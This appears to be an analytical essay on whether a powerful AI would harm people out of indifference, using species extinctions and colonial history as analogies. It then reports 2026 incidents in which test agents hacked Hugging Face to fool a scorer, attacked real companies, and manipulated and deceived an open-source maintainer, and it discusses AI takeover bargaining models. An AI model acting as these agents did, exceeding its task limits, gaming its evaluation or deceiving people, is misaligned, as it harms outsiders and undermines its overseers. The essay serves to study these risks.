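People have set out to exterminate only a few species. They succeeded with the viruses that caused smallpox and rinderpest, a cattle disease. In Tasmania, farmers blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial about the size of a large dog, for killing their sheep. The government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines between 1888 and 1909, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936.

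Deliberate killing is a greater danger to large animals than to small ones. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* found that it was the main danger to the country's large mammals, while small mammals suffered mostly from indirect causes such as habitat loss. (In conservation, "persecution" means killing animals because they are a danger or a nuisance.) Wolves and leopards can kill livestock, which gives herders a reason to shoot them that they don't have for voles. As with the wasps in the attic, a weaker party is in more danger if it can do damage.

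### Few extinctions, many fewer animals

The best evidence for benign neglect is that most species have survived. People have driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the 16th century, according to Rural 21. That is about 1% of the vertebrate species scientists have described. If an AI treated us as we have treated the average vertebrate species, humanity would probably survive.

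A species can survive the loss of most of its members. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), so their share of the total has fallen from about half to 5%. In 1850, African elephants weighed roughly as much as all 5,000 species of wild land mammals do today.

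The total weight of whales, seals and other marine mammals fell by about 70% over the same period, mainly because of industrial hunting, but only about 2% of their species died out. If humanity suffered a similar loss, 5.6 billion people would die, but our species would not be extinct.

Scientists dispute the exact weights. One rival method gives a total of 55 million tonnes for just 158 wild species. In *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Weizmann group calls that unreasonably high, partly because about 85% of the total comes from only ten species. Estimates for the time before people spread across the world are even less certain.

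The damage also grew as people became more powerful. *Destructive by nature*, a paper on the extinction of mammoths and mastodons, says that people have been wiping out species for millennia but that industrial societies have had the strongest effects. It cites estimates that nearly half of the land was wild in 1700 and only a quarter in 2000. This is evidence against the hope that a wider gap in power means less competition, at least over the range of power people have had so far. The pattern might not hold for a civilisation that could move its industry into space.

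### Do ants weigh as much as people?

Schmidhuber told BCG that the weight of all ants is "still comparable" to the weight of all humans. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) puts ants at about a fifth of our weight, based on an estimated 20 quadrillion ants containing 12 million tonnes of carbon, compared with about 60 million tonnes in people. Schultheiss and colleagues combined 489 studies that had counted ants on the ground and in trees, scaled the densities up to whole regions, and added an allowance for ants that stay in the nest.

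Earlier estimates were based on less evidence. One that put the total biomass of ants slightly above that of people relied on only two ant studies, both from Southeast Asian rainforests that are unusually rich in ants. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) reports that the first published estimate of the number of ants in the world appeared in a children's book.

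Fayle and Klimes think the new figure is probably too low, because the usual methods miss many ants in the soil and the treetops. One team that sampled every layer of a forest canopy found 806 ants per square metre, compared with an average of 55 for tropical canopies. But a separate estimate is close to the new figure. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, put the dry weight of insects, mites and similar animals in the soil at about 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about a tenth. Roughly half of dry weight is carbon, so soil ants alone contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon. Schmidhuber therefore probably overstated the weight of ants by a factor of up to five. He is right that ants outnumber us, by about 2.5 million to one.

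A large total doesn't show that we have left ants alone, though. In Fiji, 79% of the ant species found nowhere else are in decline, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*. The underlying study, *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (Liu et al., 2025), used the ants' DNA to trace some of these declines as far back as 3,000 years, to the arrival of the first people. The steepest declines came in the last few centuries, with European contact, global trade and modern farming. The researchers couldn't determine the exact cause, but nobody in Fiji was trying to get rid of rare ants. Ant species that had reached the islands more recently fared better, probably because they can live in a wider range of habitats.

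### Why ants have lasted and large animals haven't

Ants are numerous, need very little and can live in places that people don't use. Suppose an ant colony needs ten square metres and a large predator needs ten square kilometres. The land that supports one predator then has room for a million colonies. If a developer builds on 99% of it, ten thousand colonies can survive in the verges and gardens, but the predator can't live on what is left.

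Large animals also breed slowly and are worth hunting. *Geography of current and future global mammal extinction risk* found that mammals heavier than about 8.6 kilograms, a little more than a fox weighs, were at higher risk of extinction, and that the risk to mammals rose rapidly as their range shrank. According to *Bushmeat hunting and extinction risk to the world's mammals*, close to 60% of land mammals weighing over a tonne are at risk of extinction because people eat them. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* found that in the Caatinga, a dry forest region of Brazil, the average weight of medium and large mammals at a site has fallen from 390 kilograms to 90, and that the largest species fared worst.

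Like the large animals, we are heavy, breed slowly and need a lot of land to feed ourselves. But there are eight billion of us, we live almost everywhere and we adapt quickly, as the newer ants in Fiji do. Those advantages would help if an AI damaged some places and left others alone.

Places that a powerful AI left unused would help people much less if it changed the whole planet. Ants can live in the corner of a field because the farmer also needs soil, breathable air and a mild climate. An AI that didn't need a living planet might make even the places it didn't use uninhabitable for people.

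### People whom outsiders barely know

The gap in ability is smaller between peoples than between species, but the weaker party has human needs. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups in ten countries that avoid contact with outsiders. It reports that 96% of them face threats from businesses or criminals who want the resources on their land. Logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40% and agribusiness more than 20%. Survival International forecasts that more than 90 of the groups will disappear within ten years if nothing changes, but it is a campaign group and the forecast is hard to check.

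Independent evidence supports the claim that contact with outsiders is dangerous for isolated peoples, though not every number. Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs has recorded 114 reports of isolated groups but confirmed only 28, whereas Survival International counts 124 groups there. The pattern of deaths is much better established. In 1984 loggers looking for mahogany, who had nothing to gain from an epidemic, came into contact with the Nahua of south-eastern Peru. Within a few years roughly half of the Nahua were dead, mostly from infections to which they had no immunity.

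On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa people live in a forest above nickel deposits. According to Survival International, the mining companies have known about them for at least a dozen years and have ignored or denied their existence. If that is right, the companies carried on despite knowing that people lived there.

Some invaders in these cases use violence out of contempt rather than indifference. Missionaries, who presumably care about the people they approach, target more than one in six of the groups, and their visits can spread the same diseases as loggers' visits. So even people who care about a weaker group can cause deaths if they pursue something other than what the group needs.

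### Trading partners who lost their land

The history of the Cherokee of the southern Appalachians is a test of whether trade protects a weaker people. From around 1700 they sold deerskins to British colonists and bought guns, cloth and metal tools, which left both sides better off. But the traders also sold on credit, and by 1773 the Cherokee and their neighbours the Creek owed so much that they gave up more than two million acres to clear their debts.

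In the early 1800s many Cherokee farmed much as the settlers did, and some grew cotton with enslaved workers. They adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper the next year. Georgia still valued their land more than it valued them, especially after prospectors found gold there. In 1832 the state gave the land away to its white citizens by lottery. The US Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the state ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson didn't enforce it.

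In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty that gave up the nation's remaining land in the east, although the Cherokee government rejected it. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee, most of those still living there, to leave for what is now Oklahoma. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of them died in camps or on the way.

Trade was worth having while settlers were few and land was plentiful, but it stopped protecting the Cherokee when the land became more valuable, as the earlier comparison of 5 a day from trade with 50 from taking would predict. Legal title didn't protect them either, because nobody strong enough to enforce it was willing to.

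The removal of the Cherokee is a weaker example of indifference, because many settlers despised Native Americans and many other Americans defended them. The House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act by only 102 votes to 97. The 97 had various reasons for opposing it, but even with that much opposition, the Cherokee lost their land. Concern for a weaker people protects them only if it outweighs what the stronger party stands to gain, which in this case was a large area of farmland and a gold field.

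### What saved the ones that survived

Green turtles have recovered because people protected their nests, took fewer of their eggs and accidentally caught fewer turtles in fishing gear. Their numbers have risen by about 28% since the 1970s, and the IUCN has moved them from "endangered" to "least concern", according to The Namibian's *Nearly 50 000 species now face extinction*. Great whales have recovered only partly in the roughly 40 years since countries banned commercial hunting.

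Some people supported these measures for practical reasons, such as tourism or future catches. But many just wanted turtles and whales to survive, so these recoveries are better evidence for slight concern than for indifference.

Neglect can protect wildlife too. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, people left a large area around the reactor, and elk, deer and boar later became about as common there as in nearby nature reserves. The animals did well because people had no further use for the land, and nobody can count on people leaving land that is still worth farming.

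The Indian government protects one people in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands and endangers another, and the main difference seems to be how much it wants their island. The Sentinelese live on a small island that has little anyone wants, and the government forbids outsiders to approach. The Shompen live on Great Nicobar, where the government plans an industrial port, and Survival International warns that the project could wipe them out.

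Conservation also shows how a little concern can fail to protect weaker species. By common estimates, the world spends over $100 billion a year on protecting nature, or about a thousandth of its output. That share is a million times the billionth of its resources that an AI might have to give up for us. Wildlife is still declining, because leaving it enough habitat would mean giving up much more than a thousandth. People also protect the animals they notice and like, so turtles have had decades of help while hardly anybody has campaigned for the ants of Fiji.

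### Where the comparisons break down

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that the species we lose today are mostly ones that take a lot of resources to preserve. If sparing people would take only a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's resources, our history with animals is too pessimistic a guide to how it would treat us. The essay also argues that factory-farmed animals and conquered peoples suffered because others benefited from exploiting them, whereas a mature superintelligence would gain nothing from exploiting us. But the essay assumes that the superintelligence would care about us slightly, and one reader asks in the comments why AIs trained on human data would behave better than people have. Another replies, much as Christiano does, that we would survive if AIs spent the same share of their resources on us as people spend on things like protecting endangered species.

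Evolution shaped how humans treat other animals. Much of what we took from them went to feed growing families, and an AI might have no such need. But evolution also gave us curiosity and a fondness for other animals, which explain a good deal of conservation, and an indifferent AI wouldn't have those either.

Our dependence on ecosystems makes the record look better than it should. People can't poison all the air or boil the oceans without killing themselves, so even someone who cared nothing for wildlife had a reason to stop before that point. We have also been unable to use most of the planet. The deepest hole anyone has drilled goes down about 12 kilometres, a five-hundredth of the way to the centre of the Earth. Many creatures may have survived because we couldn't use the places where they lived. An AI that could use almost any matter would have fewer reasons to leave such places alone,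 unless it could get what it needed more easily in space.

Finally, the animals we displaced had no influence over what we wanted, whereas developers train AIs and so have some influence over what an AI ends up wanting, even if Soares is right that they have much less than they would like.

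## What harm have AI agents already done to people they had nothing against?

In 2026, AI agents attacked companies and people that had nothing to do with their tasks. An agent here is a language model that runs commands on a computer, sometimes for days, with little supervision. These agents were far weaker than a superintelligence, and all of them were taking security tests in which somebody had told them to break into something. But because they are AIs, they are closer to the case in question than farmers or settlers are. Investigators could also read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, although it may leave out some of what drives a model.

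### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people.

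According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied data that users had kept private and misused systems belonging to customers of two other companies.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of why the agents did it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt is the researcher who estimated how many people would die in a takeover. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' work.

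Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to do in the intended way. They had worked out the flags by other means, but believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for it. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned wanting the scorer's code or information about it. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model assigned these labels, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them carefully. OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as cheating by finding the solutions online.

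The scorer that the agents feared did not exist. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI wasn't checking the records, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already worked out.

Hugging Face's staff didn't see malice in the attack either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside the limits of their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part. Another asked the group whether it should use an account that wasn't its own to email a researcher for access to some data. A third agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the email wasn't sent. One decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen credentials. One agent noted that the attack was out of bounds, then reasoned: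 "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents were much more considerate of one another. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from them. Some joined the attack partly to help the group, so the agents' interest in one another made things worse for outsiders. Jürgen Schmidhuber, by contrast, expects AIs to leave people alone because they will be interested mainly in other AIs. OpenAI had trained its models to work together, though, so these agents' loyalty may not be typical.

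### Three companies and a false belief

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security test runs for similar behaviour. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Each model had to find a secret on another machine in a fictional setting. Anthropic told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests.

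In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with a matching name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two, it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public website, expecting a fictional company to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm that Mythos 5 hadn't known existed when it published the software. The firm checks new software for viruses,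 and Mythos 5 used the credentials it collected there to get further into the firm's systems.

In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

Irregular found a similar case involving another developer. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models attacked a real website because the site's name happened to match a fictional target's.

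The research model was inattentive rather than indifferent, like a man who mows over a frog he hasn't seen, since it stopped once it knew that somebody real was at the other end. Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. In two runs it saw what it might harm but decided that this had been put there as part of its task. Mythos 5 considered in advance that it might harm somebody real, then found reasons to believe that nobody real was there.

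Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has also published details that count against its models and is discussing an outside review with METR. It warns against reading much into the differences between the three models, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

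### Pressure on a software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its tests in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two.

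In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It looked up the project's maintainers, then invented several people and used their identities to press a maintainer to accept its code. When a user exposed the code as malicious, the agent rewrote the project's history to hide the evidence and claimed it had included the code by accident. It also arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look independent, according to The Record.

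The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no sign that the agents' actions had harmed anyone. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful.

AISI concludes that the agents did all this to finish their task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's limits. But in other runs, the agent went beyond them even though it had what it needed to succeed. AISI also hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because the need for such an instruction hadn't been clear before.

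It is unclear whether the agent knew that the maintainer was a real person, according to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. An agent that invents supporters and hides evidence clearly has a good idea of how people think, but it might do the same to a character in a game.

These cases include all three ways an AI could harm people without wishing them ill. Hugging Face had information the agents were trying to get. The security firm was harmed as a side effect of an attack on someone else. The maintainer was an obstacle to an agent's goal, and the agent tried to deceive them rather than give up.

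### How often agents left outsiders alone

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on, as the Mythos 5 agent tried to do. No outsider was harmed in the simulations. The reports on the real incidents show roughly how common such behaviour was.

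| Test | Agents or runs that acted against outsiders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | About 700 of tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Anthropic's review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI in July, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI in July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI in July, five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

In most of these tests, the great majority of agents did nothing of the kind. But many of them never had the chance, so we don't learn much from their restraint. Most of the runs that Anthropic reviewed probably never touched a real company's systems, and most of OpenAI's agents never found the place where the others were exchanging messages. Of the 533 agents that were active there around the time of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

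Agents also had less reason to look elsewhere when they could solve the tasks they were given. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

Ordinary users' agents work under tighter controls. In early experiments, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software from its commercial products. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate the company's security and safety restrictions.

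This comparison and AISI's result could both be right. Attacking a stranger doesn't help with most tasks, so a model can have a good average record and still attack strangers often when it would help. OpenAI's comparison is the better guide to what a typical customer should expect, while AISI's result is more relevant to how an agent acts when outsiders have something it needs or stand in its way.

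METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Not all of the incidents harmed outsiders.

### Harm without malice

No investigator found an agent that set out to hurt people for the sake of hurting them. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they harmed people because doing so seemed useful or because they didn't foresee the effects. This is good evidence that an AI can harm people without hating them. It also fits the earlier experiments in which language models sought resources without being told to.

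OpenAI's review of its own training suggests where some of this behaviour came from. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for it, so it took control of the computer and was also rewarded. During one training run that helped produce the main model in the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly explored and exploited systems that were out of bounds. The reward depended on the result and not on how the agent got it, so it left out something people cared about, just as the robot's objective left out clean air.

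The models give people at least some weight. The agent that vetoed the email gave up a possible source of data, and the one that refused to join the attack gave up more. Mythos 5 wrote that a real attack would not be okay. Language models have also ranked outcomes in ways that give human lives a positive value. The models may have learned a rule against manipulating people without caring about anyone the rule protects, but even then the rule gives them a reason to hold back.

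Any concern the agents had rarely changed what they did, though. Most of them would have lost only a pass on one test by leaving Hugging Face alone, but they attacked it anyway. This supports Greenblatt's worry that an agent busy with something else may never act on a small motive. But it doesn't refute the hope that slight concern would save us, because an agent might consider reading a company's files a minor wrong and still refuse to kill anybody.

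The test conditions also limit what we can conclude. The models had orders to attack computers, their usual filters were off, and some of their tasks were impossible or badly described. People would behave oddly in those conditions too. If someone hires a locksmith to break into a practice house but gives her the wrong address, the break-in isn't good evidence of her character.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to excuse in this way. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking the company was an intended part of its task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, and another called what it had found a "massive real HF security breach artifact". At least some of the agents seem to have known that they were dealing with a real company that hadn't agreed to this, but they didn't have a strong enough reason to stop.

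### Telling indifference from confusion

A fair test would keep the task the same and change only what the agent knows about the victim. Testers could run the task 1,000 times with clear signs that the target is a simulation, and 1,000 times with equally clear signs that it is a working hospital. If the agents attack the simulation 300 times but the hospital only five times, agents that attack real targets elsewhere are probably confused about what is real. If they attack each 300 times, confusion doesn't explain the attacks, and the patients' welfare seems to make no difference to the agents.

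An agent might also spare the hospital because it expects to lose marks for attacking it, so the testers would have to make clear that an attack couldn't affect its score. They should also leave out any rule against the attack, or they could mistake obedience for concern.

Telling indifference from slight concern takes a different experiment. Testers can give an agent two equally quick ways to reach its goal, one of which harms a stranger. An agent with even a tiny concern for the stranger will choose the harmless way, while an indifferent agent has no reason to prefer it. Testers can then make the harmless way slower to measure roughly how much the agent cares. If it accepts a delay of a minute but not of an hour, it cares a little.

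Outside investigators can't do such experiments unless developers let them use the models. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the internal model used by about 95% of the agents in the attack. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse the models' training data. Investigators could then recreate the moment when an agent decided to join the attack, change one fact about Hugging Face, and see whether the agent still joined.

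It would still be hard to make an agent believe the hospital was real. Mythos 5 mistook real systems for fake ones, and a model that suspects a test may behave well only because it thinks somebody is watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Good behavior in the hospital test would be more convincing if the agent mentioned the patients in its written reasoning and never raised the possibility of a test.

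## What can a weaker party rely on instead?

If testers found that a very powerful AI gave no weight to people's interests, people would need some other reason to feel safe around it. One reason people feel safe around each other is that nearly anyone can hurt anyone else, which deters attacks.

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Even a strong man has to sleep, so he too has something to fear, and he gains from a government that keeps the peace. Hobbes saw that this argument depends on the equality. He wrote that if somebody had irresistible power, that person would have no reason not to rule everyone else as he saw fit. He thought God's right to rule rested on such power.

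David Hume considered the unequal case a century later, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that they could own nothing except what we let them keep. He said that people stand in this position towards animals, and that Europeans had been tempted to see themselves in the same position towards Native Americans.

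This is hard to accept as an account of what the strong owe the weak, since a baby has rights that it can't defend. It has been more accurate as a prediction of what the strong will do. But even the creatures Hume describes can count on some kindness, because he assumes humans are kind, whereas an AI with w = 0 would have no kindness.

### A kind master

Suppose a slave's master is so easy-going that he never gives her an order. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that she still isn't free, because she can do as she likes only as long as he allows it. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to take account of the people it affects.

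The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses this account to argue against the hope of building a friendly AI. A superintelligence could interfere with anything we chose to do, and its friendliness wouldn't remove that ability. We would be like the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow concludes that superintelligent AI would be disastrous for us even if it stayed sympathetic to us forever.

Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. The comparison with God makes this somewhat plausible, since many believers think God could overrule any choice they make, and few wish for a weaker God. But they also think God is good by nature, and nobody could be that sure about a machine that a company had trained.

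Sparrow's argument shows that a master's kindness doesn't make the weaker party safe from arbitrary power. The weaker party can't correct the master's mistakes, so it has to hope there won't be any. The argument doesn't show that a kind master is as bad as an indifferent one, and most people would surely rather be kept as pets than killed.

### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed building AIs that would be kind masters. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He wanted developers to give AIs something like maternal instincts. He expected most AIs with such instincts to want to keep them, because they wouldn't want people to die. He admitted that he didn't know how to give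 AIs these instincts technically.

If it worked, built-in care would guard against all three ways of coming to harm. A mother doesn't take her baby's food, knock the baby over on her way to the door, or see the baby as an obstacle. Her care also doesn't depend on the baby being able to hurt her, so similar care in an AI could survive a widening gap in power.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to act for themselves. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AIs.

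The comparison also overstates how much control a baby has. A baby can make its mother get up at night by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives. Children gain a say as they grow up, but people couldn't develop fast enough to catch up with a superintelligence. Maternal care also favours the mother's own young. A bear with cubs is devoted to them and dangerous to everyone else, so an AI that felt motherly towards one company's customers or one country's citizens might be a threat to other people.

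The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI care about the right thing and keep caring about it, which is as much of a problem for strong care as for slight care.

### Humans who work for ants

It is also hard to say what good care would be when the carer can do things we can't imagine. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this through imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have aligned, meaning that the humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves would understand it. Conitzer leaves aside how anyone could bring this about and asks only whether the ants should be satisfied with the result.

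In one memoir, the humans only build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters. They never study the world, so when a disease strikes they don't know what to do, and colonies collapse. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They release each anteater beside a colony to make the kill more satisfying, and some eat many ants before the humans spear them. The ants can't object because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

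Tighter rules prevent the farms but leave the ants exposed to disease. If humans may only give information, they can tell the ants where to find food, but they can't explain a fungus to them. If humans may take only actions an ant would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug.

In the last two memoirs, the humans have more freedom. In one, they treat the ant hill as sacred, never alter it, and spread across the galaxy to protect it from new diseases, meteorites and the ageing of the Sun. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that a few ants should travel at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster.

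Conitzer argues that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory, even from the ants' point of view. If their hill is sacred, the ants can never live in a slightly different hill on another planet, though they might have liked to. The Council's question may have no answer, because an ant that could understand physics would no longer be much like an ant.

This is a good reason to doubt that a caring superintelligence would give us the future we want, but a weaker reason to fear for our survival. The ants with the sacred hill are probably safer than any ants alive today. People can also follow explanations, as when a doctor tells a patient roughly what a drug does. Conitzer isn't confident that this would be enough, and he suggests quantum physics is already near the limit of what people can grasp. He also suspects that many AI alignment researchers imagine a smaller gap than the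 one between us and ants.

### Trading instead of fighting

Bargains don't require an AI to care about anyone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, and their goals also differ from ours.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, start with a game between people and an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. Each side can attack or ignore the other. People attack by switching the AI off, retraining it or otherwise preventing it from pursuing its goals. The AI attacks by stopping people from pursuing theirs.

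| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by leaving them alone. It therefore does better to attack whatever they do. People can reason the same way, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if both had left the other alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

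Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be deleted could help, but only if there is enough for both sides to share. In one version of the game, people who respect this right still put the AI to work for them and keep 3,500, while the AI gets 1,500. The AI accepts because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI. If there were only 3,999 to share, no division would satisfy both, because the AI needs at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and people need at least 3,000.

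Humans and an AI couldn't just sign a contract not to attack each other, since the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than either could have gained by attacking.

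That total is less reassuring than it looks. After 1,667 trades, a real AI could keep what it had earned and attack anyway, so only the trades still to come give it a reason not to. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth δ times as much to the AI as the one before, all its future trades together are worth

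3 / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.999, that comes to 3,000, so no number of trades will be worth 5,000. Trading beats attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say the figures are only illustrative, but the problem would remain with different ones. An impatient AI may prefer to attack at once, and even a patient one may prefer to trade until people are no longer useful and then attack.

If people foresaw that second plan, they would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed end. They expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for a long time, but accept that these rights would do little good once that value ran out. Even in the trading game, if each side expects the other to attack, both do best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein see this as another reason to change the law, because granting rights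 would signal that people meant to trade.

### How much could people hold out for?

Salib and Goldstein also consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side would expect to end up with 40% on average, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%.

With a wider gap, the weaker side gets a much worse deal. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, the AI would expect to get 98% by fighting, so people could negotiate for at most 2%. We could live very well on 2% of everything, but the AI would have to keep the agreement as it grew stronger, and by then no court could force it to.

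As long as courts are stronger than the AIs, the law could guard against all three kinds of harm. An AI that had to buy land couldn't take it, and one that had rights would have less reason to fear people. Salib and Goldstein would also impose duties on AIs and fine those that broke them, and courts could use such duties to make AIs pay for damage they caused as a side effect. But these rights do nothing to restrain an AI that could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first candidates for rights are that strong, humans will die whether or not AIs get rights.

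An AI could also use its earnings to become too powerful to control. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons. They would base each fine on how much the offence helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. They think rights would reduce the danger overall, because a moderately powerful AI without them would almost certainly attack. In their model, that result depends on the numbers they chose. If developers could control such an AI without giving it rights, letting it grow rich would only make them lose control sooner.

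### Paying a cautious AI

An AI that disliked taking risks would be easier to bargain with. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources. He thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because people there have a lot to lose. An AI with a decent income and a reliable promise of more might also feel it had too much to lose by trying to take over.

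He also suggests paying AIs for information. A company could offer a model a million dollars for showing that its goals aren't the ones the company intended, or pay it for evidence about other models.

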